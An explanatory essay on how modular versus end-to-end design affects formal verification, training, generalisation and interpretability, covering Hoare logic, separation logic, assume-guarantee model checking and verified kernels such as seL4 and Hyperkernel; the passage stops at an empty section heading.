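# Modular and end-to-end designs: how architecture affects proof, training, generalisation and interpretability

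## Programs, proofs, modules and networks: the terms and the claim

Modular design means building a system from parts that interact only through stated interfaces. Engineers build most large software this way. Developers usually build neural networks, the programs behind current AI systems, differently. They fix the overall structure, and an automatic procedure then adjusts all the numbers inside it together. Computer scientists have argued since the 1960s that systems with clear internal divisions are better. Whether that is right depends on what "better" means and on what the designer has divided.

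### Specifications, proofs and verifiers

A specification is a precise statement of what a program or network must do. The specification for a sorting program requires that the output be in ascending order and that it contain exactly the items of the input, each the same number of times. Without the second requirement, a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification.

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification on every allowed input, with a machine checking the proof. Testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. However, a proof doesn't show that the specification is complete. If a specification for sorting requires only that the output be in order, a program that throws the user's data away could still be proved to meet it.

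A verifier is a tool that checks such claims. It is sound if it never accepts a false claim, but a sound verifier may still fail to accept a true one. For example, suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and the claim is that x − x is less than 0.5. A simple verifier that tracks only the range of each quantity ignores the fact that both quantities are the same x, so it computes a range of −1 to 1 for the result. That range is correct but too wide to confirm the claim. Provability, meaning how feasible it is to find and check a proof that a given system meets a given specification, therefore depends partly on the method of proof.

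### Modules, networks and training

A module is a part of a system that other parts use only through a stated interface, which consists of the values or signals that pass between two modules. For example, other code gives a phone book module a name and gets back a number. A programmer can change how the module stores its entries, such as by replacing a sorted list with another arrangement, without changing the code that uses it. A monolithic system has no such internal boundaries, so nobody can specify, check or train its parts separately.

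A neural network is a function built from layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the results and a constant, and applies a fixed rule to the sum. One common rule, ReLU, keeps a positive sum and replaces a negative one with 0. Two units are enough to compute the absolute value of x. One computes ReLU(x), the other computes ReLU(−x), and the output is the sum of the two. For x = −3, the units give 0 and 3, so the output is 3.

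In that example a person can pick the weights by hand. For larger networks, developers use gradient descent, a procedure that measures the error of the output, works out which small change to each weight would reduce it, makes those changes and repeats. Suppose a network with one weight computes w·x, and the right answer for x = 2 is 6. With w = 1, the output is 2 and the squared error is 16. The slope of the error with respect to w is −16, so subtracting one tenth of the slope from w raises w to 2.6 and reduces the error to 0.64. The next step raises w to 2.92, and further steps bring it closer to 3.

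End-to-end training applies this procedure to a whole system, adjusting all of its parameters together to reduce the error of its final output. For example, a developer who wants to turn spoken French into written English can train one network to transcribe French and another to translate French text, then run them in sequence. This is a pipeline, which speech researchers call a "cascade", and the French text is its interface. Alternatively, the developer can train a single network on French recordings paired with English translations, without using any French text. A middle option keeps the single network but also trains it to produce the correct French transcript along the way. Training a system on the results of sub-tasks, in addition to the final answer, is called intermediate supervision.

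### Two programs, one function

A specification like those above concerns only what a program returns, but two programs with the same outputs can differ greatly in how hard they are to verify.

Program A takes a whole number n, ignores it and returns 0. Program B takes n, computes 2n + 4 and searches for two primes that add up to it, returning 0 if it finds a pair and 1 if there is none. For n = 48, B computes 100, which is 3 + 97, and returns 0. As n goes up from 0, 2n + 4 takes every even value greater than 2.

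Proving that A always returns 0 takes one line, but proving the same of B requires proving the Goldbach conjecture, posed in 1742, that every even number greater than 2 is the sum of two primes. According to the blog Explaining Science (2019, updated November 2026), nobody has proved or disproved it, though computers have confirmed it for every even number below 4 × 10^18. B therefore returns 0 on roughly its first two billion billion inputs, far more than any ordinary test suite would cover. If the conjecture is true, A and B compute the same function.

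The difficulty also depends on which values of n the specification covers. Computer searches have already settled the question for every n below a billion, but they cover only about a ninth of the numbers that fit in 64 bits.

The example is artificial, since nobody would write B in order to return 0. A and B show that provability depends on how a program computes its answers, but they do not show that dividing a program into modules makes it provable. B is perfectly modular. Its test for primes and its search over pairs are separate parts with clear specifications, and a student could verify each of them. But nobody can yet prove the claim about the whole program from those parts, because that step needs number theory nobody has.

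The same gap appears in very small networks. A network that outputs ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) always outputs 0, but for x between 0 and 1 the range-tracking verifier can only prove that the output is between −1 and 1. If the two output weights are set to 0, the same verifier immediately proves that the output is 0. The obstacle in the original network is only the method, since a verifier that tracked that the two units are identical would finish in one step, whereas no known method does the same for B.

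Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, puts a general limit on verification. No procedure can decide, for every program, whether the function it computes has a given property, if some programs' functions have that property and others' lack it. The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. For example, suppose a procedure could decide whether a program always returns 0. Given any program P and input x, we can write a program Q that ignores its own input, runs P on x and then returns 0. Q always returns 0 exactly when P halts on x, so the procedure could also decide whether any program halts on a given input. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this.

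The theorem rules out a single procedure that answers the question for every program. It does not prevent a proof that A is correct, nor does it make the question about B undecidable, because either "print yes" or "print no" is a program that answers it correctly, though nobody knows which. A sound verifier is still possible if it sometimes gives no answer. Designers can also restrict themselves to kinds of program for which the question is decidable, such as programs without loops whose inputs have a fixed, finite size, and programmers can write code with the proof in mind. Most working code, unlike B, has loops that do simple things, so a proof by induction, which checks the starting point and then a typical step, is often enough.

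### Where the case for modules comes from

Simon (1962), in *The Architecture of Complexity*, gave an early general argument for dividing systems into parts. He found that many complex systems, including organisms, firms and economies, are "nearly decomposable", meaning that interactions are strong within each part and weak, but not negligible, between parts. His example is a building with perfectly insulated outer walls, good insulation between rooms, and thin partitions dividing each room into cubicles. If every cubicle starts at a different temperature, the cubicles within a room reach nearly the same temperature after a few hours, while the rooms still differ. After some days the whole building is almost uniform. Each room therefore behaves almost independently of the others in the short run and depends on them only in aggregate in the long run, so one thermometer per room is enough to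 follow the building's temperature. Simon acknowledged that vanishingly few of all conceivable systems have this strong property, though he thought it common in nature.

He argued that such systems also come into being faster, and illustrated this with two watchmakers who make watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by the phone. Tempus's unfinished watch falls to pieces whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger assembly, and joins ten of those into a watch, so he loses only a few parts' work at each interruption. With a one in a hundred chance of interruption at each part, Simon estimated that Tempus needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. (An exact calculation on the same assumptions gives about 2,000. Simon counted five parts for each of Hora's attempts, but a successful attempt takes ten.) Hora's advantage depends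 heavily on how frequent the interruptions are. Without interruptions he is slower, because his 111 assemblies take 1,110 steps and Tempus's watch takes 1,000. He is faster only when interruptions are more frequent than about one in 5,000 parts.

The paper's other parable is closer to machine learning. A safe has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a blind search takes about 5 × 10^19 trials on average. If the safe is defective and each dial clicks at its correct setting, the searcher can set the dials one at a time, which takes about 500 trials on average. The clicks serve as intermediate supervision. They help this much because the correct setting of each dial does not depend on the others and each click is reliable. Neither condition is guaranteed in a real learning problem.

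Simon also suggested in *The Architecture of Complexity* (1962) that we may be largely unable to understand complex systems that have no hierarchy of parts, because analysing them would take more memory and computation than people have.

Edsger Dijkstra, a Dutch computer scientist, connected a program's structure to the work of proving it correct. In 1968 he described an operating system, "THE", that his group had built in layers, each relying only on the layers below. In his notes on structured programming, from around 1970, he recommended composing programs from a few simple constructs (sequence, choice and loop) so that the effort of reasoning about a program stays in proportion to its length. A program with 20 two-way choices in a row has more than a million paths. If the programmer can state the net effect of each choice, whichever branch the program takes, a reader only has to check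 40 branches and how the 20 effects combine. Where the net effect has no short description, the reader has to follow the separate paths.

Parnas (1972), in *On the Criteria To Be Used in Decomposing Systems into Modules*, asked where a programmer should draw the boundaries between modules, which neither Simon nor Dijkstra had settled. He noted that the systems people most often cited as problem cases were already highly modular. He compared two designs for a small indexing program that takes lines of text, forms every rotation of each line ("the red car", "red car the", "car the red") and lists all the rotations in alphabetical order. The conventional design follows a flowchart, with one module each for input, rotation, alphabetising and output, and another to control them. These modules share tables in memory. In Parnas's alternative, each module hides one design decision from the rest.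 Only the line-storage module contains the details of how characters are stored in memory, and other modules call it to get, for example, the third character of the second word of line 7.

Parnas then considered changes a programmer might later want. A new way of packing characters into memory means altering every module of the flowchart design but only one module of the alternative. The flowchart design is also harder to understand, because nobody can understand its output module without knowing something about how the earlier modules work. Parnas argued from a worked example, a program he thought a good programmer could finish in a week or two, and he called his verdict on comprehensibility subjective. He acknowledged that the information-hiding design can run much more slowly, because control passes constantly between modules. His remedy was a tool that merges the routines into the final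 code, where the module boundaries may no longer be visible. He also found a mistake in his own interface. It fixed the order of the rotations, which no other module needed, and so ruled out some good implementations.

### Four claims, three kinds of modularity

These authors had different benefits in mind, which the present-day case for modular design tends to conflate. Its four claims are that modular designs are easier to prove correct, are easier to train, generalise better to new combinations of familiar parts, and are easier for people to understand. Dijkstra's argument is relevant to proof, and the example of the clicking safe to training. Parnas expected faster development, easier changes and better comprehension, but did not discuss learning. He came closest to generalisation when he reported that one decomposition had served for a compiler and several interpreters of the same language,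 with many routines needing only slight changes. A programmer recombined those parts, whereas a network trained on red circles and blue squares has to handle a blue circle unaided.

A design can help with one of proof, training, generalisation and interpretability without helping with the others. Anyone can understand program B in a minute, but nobody can prove that it always returns 0. The clicks make a safe easy to open without explaining how the lock works. A transcript in the middle of a speech translator lets a person see where a mistake came in, but it discards the speaker's tone of voice, which the translation may need. Gradient descent can fail on a task made of several sub-tasks even when it easily learns each one alone. A design that is hard to train as a whole may therefore be easy to train in pieces, but that is little evidence that anyone can verify the result.

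"Modular" is ambiguous too. It can mean separate code, where the source text is divided into parts with interfaces. It can mean separate training, where each part gets its weights from its own data and error measure, as in the speech pipeline. Or it can mean separate function inside one network, where distinct groups of units do distinct jobs, whether or not anyone planned it. A researcher can test for separate function by disabling one group of units and checking whether only one ability suffers. Simon's near-decomposability suggests another test, which compares how strongly units interact within groups and between them.

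None of these guarantees another. Parnas pointed out that his two designs could turn into the same running program, so the division of the code may not be visible in what the machine executes. The code for a large language model usually has a separate component for each type of layer, but developers train all the layers together, and researchers have to measure whether distinct functions form inside. In a pipeline of separately trained networks, each module may be monolithic inside.

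Proof depends most on whether anyone can write a specification at the boundary between components. When a transcriber passes French text to a translator, people can state and check what the text means. The code also marks a clear boundary between two layers of a jointly trained network, but the layers pass perhaps several thousand numbers across it, and usually nobody knows what those numbers should be.

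## How a proof of a whole is built from proofs of its parts

A statement at the boundary between two parts is useful in a proof because it can be the conclusion of one argument and the premise of the next. Hoare's *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming* (1969) set out axioms and inference rules for reasoning about programs in this way, and many software verifiers are still based on them.

### From one line to the next

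The basic unit is the Hoare triple, written {P} C {Q}, where C is a piece of code and P and Q are conditions on its variables. The triple is true if, whenever P holds before C runs and C finishes, Q holds afterwards. It can be true even if C never finishes, so termination needs a separate proof.

For an assignment, we can work backwards. Suppose y ≥ 1 must hold after y := x + 1. Replacing y with x + 1 gives x + 1 ≥ 1, or x ≥ 0, which must hold beforehand. So {x ≥ 0} y := x + 1 {y ≥ 1} is true. {y ≥ 1} z := 10/y {z ≤ 10} is also true, because 10/y is at most 10 whenever y is at least 1. The sequencing rule lets us conclude {P} C; D {Q} from {P} C {R} and {R} D {Q}. Applying it to these two statements proves that if x ≥ 0 at the start, then z ≤ 10 after both lines.

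Checking the line z := 10/y requires knowing only that y ≥ 1. If a programmer changes the line before it from y := x + 1 to y := x² + 3, the proof needs just one new check, that the new line still guarantees y ≥ 1. But the condition y ≥ 1 doesn't include the fact that y = x + 1, which is needed to prove that z(x + 1) = 10. A proof of that result would need the stronger condition y = x + 1 between the two lines, and the programmer's change would then break it. A weaker condition between parts leaves more freedom to change them but supports fewer conclusions about the whole.

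A loop can run any number of times, so nobody can write out one triple per step. The proof uses an invariant instead, a condition that holds at the start and that every step preserves. Take a program that sets s and i to 0 and then, while i < n, adds 1 to i and adds the new i to s. We want to prove that it ends with s = n(n + 1)/2 for any whole number n ≥ 0. The condition "s = i(i + 1)/2 and i ≤ n" is enough:

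- At the start, both sides of the equation are 0, and 0 ≤ n.
- A step changes s to i(i + 1)/2 + (i + 1), which equals (i + 1)(i + 2)/2, as the formula requires for the new i. Since i was below n, the new i is at most n.
- When the loop stops, i is no longer below n, so i = n and the formula gives the result.

*Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) describes the same three checks in Dafny, a programming language with a built-in verifier.

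A condition can be true at every moment of every run without being an invariant in this sense. In the program above, s is never negative, but "s ≥ 0" alone is not an invariant, because a step from s = 0 and i = −5, a state the program never reaches, gives s = −4. Adding "i ≥ 0" to the condition fixes this by excluding such states. Much of the work of verification is finding such additions, and in a large system they can involve variables from many parts of the system.

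### Procedures and their contracts

A procedure is a named piece of code that other code can call. Its contract consists of an assumption about its inputs and a guarantee about its outputs. Binary search, for example, looks for a value in a list by repeatedly halving the range. Its contract assumes that the list is in ascending order and guarantees that the result is either a position holding the value or a signal that the value is absent. The verifier checks the procedure's code against the contract once. At each call, it checks only that the list is in order and relies on the guarantee for the result.

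Without contracts, the verifier would have to analyse the procedure's code again at every call. Suppose a program has ten procedures in a chain, each calling the next twice. Copying the code in at every call produces 512 copies of the last procedure and 1,023 procedure bodies in total. With contracts, the verifier checks only ten bodies and 18 calls.

With contracts, it also doesn't matter who wrote the code. In one test in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework* (2026), an AI agent must implement a software component whose contracts the evaluators have already fixed. Dafny checks the agent's code against those contracts before compiling it, so callers can rely on the contracts without knowing how the agent implemented the component.

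Someone still has to write the contracts correctly. *Beyond Postconditions* (2025) tested whether language models could write contracts from informal descriptions of short programming tasks. On a single attempt, 66.7% to 81.1% of the contracts were sound, meaning roughly that a correct program satisfies them. With ten attempts, the models produced at least one sound contract for 90.0% to 93.9% of tasks, and newer models may do better. Verifiers that received an unsound contract often raised many more false alarms. A contract that guarantees too little, like the sorting specification that doesn't require the output to contain the original items, is harder to notice because the problem appears only when a caller needs the missing guarantee.

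### What a part leaves unchanged

Suppose a program has stored numbers in a million memory cells and calls a procedure that changes one of them. Everything already proved about the other 999,999 should still be true, but this does not follow from a contract that mentions only the changed cell, because two names can refer to the same cell. If the addresses x and y are equal, writing 2 at x also changes the value at y. Listing every unchanged cell in the contract would solve the problem, but the contract would then be as long as the memory.

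Separation logic, which John Reynolds, Peter O'Hearn, Samin Ishtiaq and Hongseok Yang developed, extends Hoare's system with a new kind of "and". The formula P ∗ F means that the memory divides into two pieces with no cell in common, one satisfying P and the other F. The frame rule allows {P ∗ F} C {Q ∗ F} to be concluded from {P} C {Q}, provided that C does not modify any variable mentioned in F. Instituto Superior Técnico's lecture notes *Software Specification* give an example with two cells. Writing 2 at x turns "x holds 0" into "x holds 2". By the frame rule, it also turns "y holds 0 ∗ x holds 0" into "y holds 0 ∗ x holds 2". The star already excludes the case where x and y are the same cell.

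The rule is sound because a triple in separation logic is stronger than one of Hoare's. P must cover every existing cell that C uses, so C cannot touch anything in F. O'Hearn's (2019) survey of the field calls these cells the code's footprint and says the frame rule lets the reasoning scale, because a proof can be about as large as the footprint, however big the program is. The same idea extends to threads, which are pieces of a program that run at the same time. If two threads have separate footprints, a proof can deal with each one without considering the other.

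The frame rule is also the basis of Infer, a tool that Facebook runs on its own code. Nobody could write contracts by hand for all of that code, so Infer works them out with a method called bi-abduction. The documentation page *Separation logic and bi-abduction* describes the method as a way to automate reasoning about footprints. If a procedure needs cells x and y, and the code calling it is known to have x and z, Infer works out together what is missing (y) and what is left over (z). It adds y to the caller's precondition, and the frame rule ensures that z is unchanged. Infer stores a summary of each procedure and uses it wherever other code calls that procedure, so it does not have to analyse the whole program again after a change.

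Facebook's *Finding inter-procedural bugs at scale with Infer* (2017) reports that this works on code bases of millions of lines with thousands of modifications a day. For several types of bug, most of the bugs Infer found spanned more than one procedure, so tools that look at one procedure at a time could not have found them. Between early 2014 and 2019, according to Facebook (2019), developers fixed over 100,000 issues found by Infer before the code reached production.

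This is probably the best evidence that reasoning part by part can scale, but Infer establishes something much weaker than correctness. It looks for particular faults, such as misuse of memory or, with Blackshear, Gorogiannis and colleagues' *RacerD*, data races, where two threads use the same data at once without coordination and at least one changes it. Distefano, Fähndrich and colleagues, in *Scaling Static Analyses at Facebook*, recommend balancing missed bugs against reports that developers ignore, so a clean result is not a proof. Infer can also look for general faults like these without the programmer specifying what the program is meant to do.

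### Parts that run at the same time

Many systems have components, such as servers exchanging messages, that interact at every step. A common way to verify these systems is model checking, in which a tool explores every state that a finite model of the system can reach. The number of joint states can grow exponentially with the number of components, which researchers call state explosion. Ten components with 10 states each have up to 10^10 joint states.

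Assume-guarantee reasoning is meant to avoid this. It proves each component's guarantee under an assumption about its surroundings, then shows that the other components satisfy the assumption. Păsăreanu, Giannakopoulou and colleagues (2008), in *Learning to divide and conquer*, write ⟨A⟩ M ⟨P⟩ to mean that any system that contains M and satisfies A also satisfies P. Their simplest rule has two premises:

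- ⟨A⟩ M₁ ⟨P⟩: the first component ensures P, provided that A holds.
- ⟨true⟩ M₂ ⟨A⟩: the second component ensures A, with no assumption of its own.

From these it follows that M₁ and M₂ running together satisfy P.

Their example is a communication channel with two components. Input takes in an item, sends it to Output and waits for an acknowledgement. Output receives the item, delivers it and then acknowledges it. P requires intake and delivery to alternate, starting with an intake. Input cannot ensure this alone, because a partner that acknowledged too early would make it take in a second item before the first was delivered. A suitable assumption A is that the partner never delivers before Input has sent something and never acknowledges an item before delivering it. Input satisfies P with any such partner, and Output is one. Neither check requires the full behaviour of both components.

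Suppose a 5-state assumption is enough for each of the ten components in the larger system. Checking one component then involves at most 10 × 5 = 50 combinations, so ten checks explore about 500 instead of 10^10. If the checker also has to track a 5-state guarantee for each component, the total is about 2,500, still far fewer than 10^10.

This method saves work only if the assumption stays small. An exact description of the other nine components has up to 10^9 states. Each check would then explore up to 10^10 combinations, and ten checks would take ten times as much work as checking the whole system once. The two approaches take equal work when each assumption has 10^8 states. The rule does not guarantee that a small enough assumption exists. It can prove any true property of this kind if we use M₂ itself as the assumption, but that saves no work.

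The figure of 10^10 is an upper limit. Ten counters that always advance together reach only 10 joint states, so a tool can explore the whole system almost instantly. Splitting the proof helps when the components are independent enough to produce many combinations, but a short assumption can still describe how they depend on each other.

### Why circular assumptions need care

In the channel, Output satisfies A whatever Input does. But often each component meets its guarantee only if the other meets its own, and then the argument can be circular.

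Suppose one process repeatedly copies y into x, another repeatedly copies x into y, and both variables start at 0. Then x stays 0 if y does, and y stays 0 if x does. Both variables do stay 0, but these two statements alone do not prove it, since they would also be true if both variables became 1. The proof is by induction over time. Both variables are 0 at the start, and if both have been 0 up to some step, neither process can write anything else at the next step.

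The argument fails if "stays 0" is replaced with "eventually becomes 1 and remains 1". Each process still ensures that its own variable eventually settles at 1 if the other's does. But in the actual system both variables stay at 0 for ever. Induction doesn't work here because there is no particular step at which an "eventually" property is first violated.

A sound circular rule therefore needs a guarantee that holds one step further than the assumption it relies on. Components that react to each other within the same step can violate this condition too. *Decomposing Formal Specifications Into Assume-Guarantee Contracts for Hierarchical System Design*, a Caltech thesis, compares several combinations of component type and specification, only one of which avoids circular dependence. In that combination, the components are Moore machines, whose outputs depend on their current state and not on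 the current input, and each step of the guarantee depends only on earlier steps of the assumption.

### Does splitting pay?

For a long time the main obstacle was finding the assumptions. In *You Assume, We Guarantee* (1998), Henzinger, Qadeer and Rajamani tried the method on large verification problems and found that success depended critically on building suitable simplified models of a component's surroundings, which took human insight.

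Păsăreanu and colleagues automated this step with L*, an algorithm that learns a finite-state machine from queries. L* proposes an assumption, and a model checker tests it against both components. If the test fails, the checker returns a sequence of events that shows either a real fault in the system or an error in the assumption. If the assumption is wrong, L* revises it. In the channel example, L* first proposed a partner that never delivers anything but may acknowledge at any time. The checker found the run "input, send, acknowledge, input", in which two intakes occur with no delivery between them. The next assumption completed the proof. For finite systems, the procedure always terminates with a correct answer, given enough time and memory.

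Generating assumptions automatically also made a systematic test possible. Cobleigh, Avrunin and Clarke published one in 2006 and a longer version, *Breaking up is hard to do*, in 2008. They tried every way of dividing each of a set of systems into two, using two verifiers, FLAVERS and LTSA. They then increased the number of repeated tasks in each system to see whether checking the parts separately could handle larger versions than checking the whole. It did so in only a few cases, and only for versions a few sizes larger, which they called discouraging.

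The study covered all the two-way splits, so a poor choice of boundary is unlikely to explain the result. It leaves open whether dividing a system into more parts, or using assumptions written by someone who understands the design, would work better.

The timings in *Learning to divide and conquer* are fairly similar, but Păsăreanu and colleagues draw a more favourable conclusion from them. One of their models represents flight software for NASA's Mars Exploration Rovers, in which an arbiter manages resources that several users compete for. They check whether the rover ever drives and communicates at the same time, which it must not do.

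| Users | Checking the whole system | Checking parts with learned assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.02 s | 1.6 s |
| 3 | 0.11 s | 4.8 s |
| 4 | 1.5 s | 13.7 s |
| 5 | 27.7 s | 35.2 s |
| 6 | Ran out of memory | 91.8 s |

The whole-system check was faster whenever it finished, but its resource use also grew more quickly, and at six users only the split check produced an answer. The other systems in these experiments never became large enough for that to happen, and whole-system checking was faster on all of them. Păsăreanu and colleagues deliberately chose properties that were hard for their method. By their account, learned assumptions had done better than whole-system checking on most of the 13 properties that Cobleigh and colleagues tested on two of these systems.

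Păsăreanu and colleagues also found that an assumption can be much smaller if it covers fewer of the messages that pass between the parts. In a small example, two clients ask a server for a shared resource, and the property is that only one of them uses it at a time. An assumption that covers all eight kinds of message between the clients and the server needs eight states, but three are enough if it covers only "grant" and "cancel" for each client. For the rover model with three users, divided into two parts, the restricted assumption had 8 states, while the unrestricted one had reached 377 when the run hit the time limit. Leaving out too many messages causes false alarms. If the assumption omits one client's "cancel" message, the checker reports a violation that cannot happen, because the check no longer tracks when that client gives the resource back. The tool therefore starts with few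 messages and adds more whenever it finds a false alarm.

More recent work has mostly changed how the system is divided. *Recomposition* (Dardik, Porter and Kang, 2024) breaks a system into small components and regroups them before checking. One example is Two Phase Commit, a protocol in which a manager tells several databases to commit a transaction only if all of them are ready. The property to be checked is that no two databases disagree about the outcome. With ten databases, the model checker TLC had not finished after an hour and 48 million states. Checking four components separately took 92 seconds, and checking them regrouped into three took 51 seconds.

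On their full set of benchmarks, with one processor thread and groupings chosen by hand, the split method and TLC were each faster on 14 and tied on five. But the split method completed 29 benchmarks to TLC's 24, and it was faster on every system that broke into at least four components. Cobleigh and colleagues had divided each system into only two. Dardik and colleagues' automatic version runs four groupings in parallel, one of which is the undivided system, so it loses little time when splitting doesn't help. Splitting has also helped with other kinds of property. *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (2023), a study of what groups of factory robots can bring about, reports that splitting made it possible to verify distinctly more complex systems than checking the full model did.

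Model checking covers a fixed number of databases. Proving that a protocol works for any number usually requires an invariant, which, as in the summing loop, may have to be much stronger than the property itself. Dardik and Kang (2025), in *Compositional Inductive Invariant Inference via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning*, argue that these invariants become complicated mainly because every step of the whole system has to preserve them. They therefore give each component a contract and look for an invariant that only that component's steps have to preserve. Together, the components' invariants form an invariant for the whole system.

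Splitting Two Phase Commit into three components gave only a small gain in speed. Endive, an automatic tool, took 34.8 seconds to find an invariant for the whole protocol, and 15.4, 30.4 and 6.1 seconds for the components. Analysing the components in parallel therefore saved about four seconds, but analysing them one after another would have taken about 52 seconds.

Their other case, a protocol that MongoDB uses to keep copies of a database consistent, is more impressive. Endive found no invariant for the whole protocol, so Dardik and Kang wrote one by hand, and its machine-checked proof took 1,686 steps. The proofs for the three components took 372 steps in total (61, 123 and 188). The number of conditions was similar, with 18 clauses across the separate invariants and 17 in the global one. The saving probably came from having fewer protocol steps to check each condition against, and from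 contracts that already contained the most useful intermediate facts. For example, one component guarantees that there is at most one leader in each election term, and the component that manages the log assumes it. A programmer who wanted a different election scheme could prove that guarantee for the new scheme and keep the log's proof unchanged.

Dardik and Kang divided both protocols and wrote all the contracts by hand, and Endive found the invariant for only one of the three MongoDB components. Finding good boundaries and assumptions is still the hard part, as it was for Henzinger and colleagues in 1998.

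### Deadlock and leaks

The rules above work for a property only if the contracts contain everything relevant to it. For some properties, specifying what each component returns or which events it allows is not enough.

Deadlock is a standard example. Two processes each need two locks, which give exclusive access to two bank accounts. One process takes lock 1 and then lock 2, and the other takes them in the reverse order. Each process always finishes when it runs alone. If they run together, each may take its first lock and then wait forever for the lock the other holds. Checking the system against a specification that lists only forbidden events will not reveal the problem, because a stopped system does nothing forbidden.

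One remedy is to number all the locks and have every contract require that a process holding a lock request only locks with higher numbers. This prevents deadlock, because if processes were waiting for each other in a circle, the one holding the highest-numbered lock in the circle would be waiting for a lower-numbered lock, which its contract forbids. To prove that every process eventually gets its locks, the contracts must also guarantee that holders release them and that the system does not pass over a waiting process indefinitely. No component's author can choose the numbering alone, because it covers the whole system, and each procedure's contract has to list the locks that the procedure takes indirectly by calling other procedures.

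Confidentiality fails to compose in a different way. Let s be a secret bit and r a random bit that is equally likely to be 0 or 1. One component publishes s if r is 0 and the opposite of s if r is 1. Another publishes r. Each output on its own is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is, so neither reveals anything about s, but anyone who sees both can work it out. The proof for the first component depended on an unstated assumption that r stays hidden. Stating it would have exposed the conflict with the second component.

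An ordinary contract cannot express secrecy, because it describes one run at a time and secrecy is a relation between runs. For example, a procedure whose contract guarantees only that it returns 0 or 1 could return a secret bit and still satisfy its contract. For programs that make no random choices, a contract can instead require that any two runs with the same public inputs have the same public outputs, whatever the secrets are. If two procedures satisfy this requirement and the public outputs of the first are the public inputs of the second, running them in sequence satisfies it too.

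The clause protects only what the contract lists as an output. For example, a password check might compare characters from left to right and stop at the first mismatch. It then takes slightly longer when more of the opening characters are right, so an attacker who can time it can guess the password one character at a time. Always comparing every character removes that difference, but proving that the leak is gone requires a contract that includes running time as an output.

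## How design choices change the cost of proving real software

A program's design determines how many invariants and contracts its proof needs, so teams trying to verify working software have usually changed it too. The best-documented examples are kernels, the parts of operating systems that run with full access to the hardware. A fault in a kernel can therefore undermine every other program on the machine.

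### seL4, a kernel designed along with its proof

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that it does only what needs full hardware access and leaves jobs such as running device drivers to ordinary programs. Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, proved that its C code always behaves as its specification allows, which to their knowledge nobody had done before for a complete general-purpose kernel. seL4 has 8,700 lines of C and 600 of assembly. Trustworthy Systems, the group behind it, counts 7,500 lines of C as verified, because the proof leaves out the code that starts the kernel. The proof also assumes that the compiler, the assembly code and the hardware work correctly.

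Klein and colleagues did the proof in two steps. They first proved that a detailed model of the kernel does only what the abstract specification allows, and then that the C code does only what the detailed model allows. The abstract specification describes what each kernel operation does but not how. For example, it lets the scheduler pick any ready thread, while the detailed model fixes the rule for choosing one and the data structures that the rule uses. The first step took eight person-years and the second less than three. About 80% of the work in the first step went into invariants.

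Invariants took a lot of work to prove because the parts of a kernel share data. Suppose the scheduler keeps its threads in a list where each entry points to the next and the previous one. Every operation in the kernel that writes through a pointer has to keep these links consistent, even if it is unrelated to scheduling. A kernel with 50 operations and 50 such invariants has up to 2,500 combinations to check, and doubling both numbers gives 10,000. Proof effort can therefore grow much faster than the code, unless the design prevents most operations from accessing most of the data.

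Small changes to the seL4 kernel could require a lot of new proof work if they broke assumptions that other operations relied on. Adding a call that runs a short sequence of existing calls took a day to design and build, and less than a week to re-verify. Another change let the kernel create and delete single-use permissions to reply to a message. It affected less than 5% of the code, but it broke assumptions behind many other operations. Re-verifying the kernel took about a person-year, or 17% of the original proof effort.

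Klein and colleagues made several design choices to keep the proof manageable. The kernel checks for interrupts, which are signals from devices that need attention, only at a few chosen points. No other operation can start between those points, so the proof doesn't have to cover one operation running halfway through another. Devices may wait longer as a result. Applications control how the kernel's memory is used, so the proof only has to show that the allocation mechanism works, not that applications use it sensibly. The verified kernel runs on one processor. The programmers also avoided some features of C, including pointers to local variables, calls through function pointers and "goto".

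These choices slowed the kernel only slightly. Sending a message took 224 processor cycles using a fast version of the code that was not yet part of the verified kernel, compared with 206 for hand-written assembly in a similar kernel. An attempt to verify a Unix kernel at UCLA in the 1970s had needed simplifications that made the kernel about ten times slower.

Designing and writing seL4 took 2.2 person-years, and the proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and libraries. The proof script has 200,000 lines. Klein and colleagues estimated that they could verify another kernel the same way in six person-years.

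### Hyperkernel and bounded operations

In *Hyperkernel* (2017), Nelson, Sigurbjarnarson and colleagues set out to build a kernel that a computer could verify without a hand-written proof. Their tool uses an SMT solver, which searches for values that make a logical formula true. It looks for a starting state and inputs that would make the code violate its specification. If the solver shows that none exist, the code meets its specification, and if it finds some, the programmer gets a test case that triggers the bug.

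The tool builds the formula by writing out every step the code might take, so it can't handle loops with no fixed limit, and long loops slow it down. Nelson and colleagues therefore redesigned the kernel's interface so that each of its 50 operations takes a small, fixed number of steps. In Unix, for example, the call "dup" gives a program a second number for a file it has open. The standard requires the kernel to choose the lowest unused number, so the kernel has to search a table. In Hyperkernel, the program proposes a number and the kernel only checks that it is free.

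The solver verifies the whole kernel in about 15 minutes on an eight-core machine. Raising the maximum number of memory pages a hundredfold did not noticeably change that time, because no operation loops over all the pages. Programmers wrote 1,264 lines of specifications and invariants for 7,419 lines of kernel code. Once the tools were ready, one researcher could verify a new system call within an hour.

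In return, Nelson and colleagues gave up standard Unix behaviour and support for multiple processors. They moved much of the work of starting a program into unverified libraries outside the kernel. Of eight relevant bugs recently fixed in xv6, the teaching system on which they based Hyperkernel, three were in the code that loads programs. Similar bugs could still occur in Hyperkernel's libraries, but they could not harm the kernel. A simple kernel call takes 490 cycles, compared with 125 on Linux, because Hyperkernel uses a hardware feature to keep its memory addresses separate from those of other programs, which simplifies the proof. The same feature makes some other operations faster. For example, a program can start handling a memory fault after 615 cycles, compared with 2,917 on Linux.

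A programming language can impose similar limits on its users. Reflex, a language for programs that react to events, automates proofs by restricting both what programmers can write and which properties they can specify. But forbidding unbounded loops is not enough to make a program easy to verify. A language with that rule could still allow program B, the Goldbach search, because B never has to look for primes above 2n + 4. Hyperkernel's stricter rule is that the number of steps must not depend on the size of the data. Code that follows this rule cannot sort a list of arbitrary length, so programmers have to do such work elsewhere and verify it another way.

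### Layers and compiler passes

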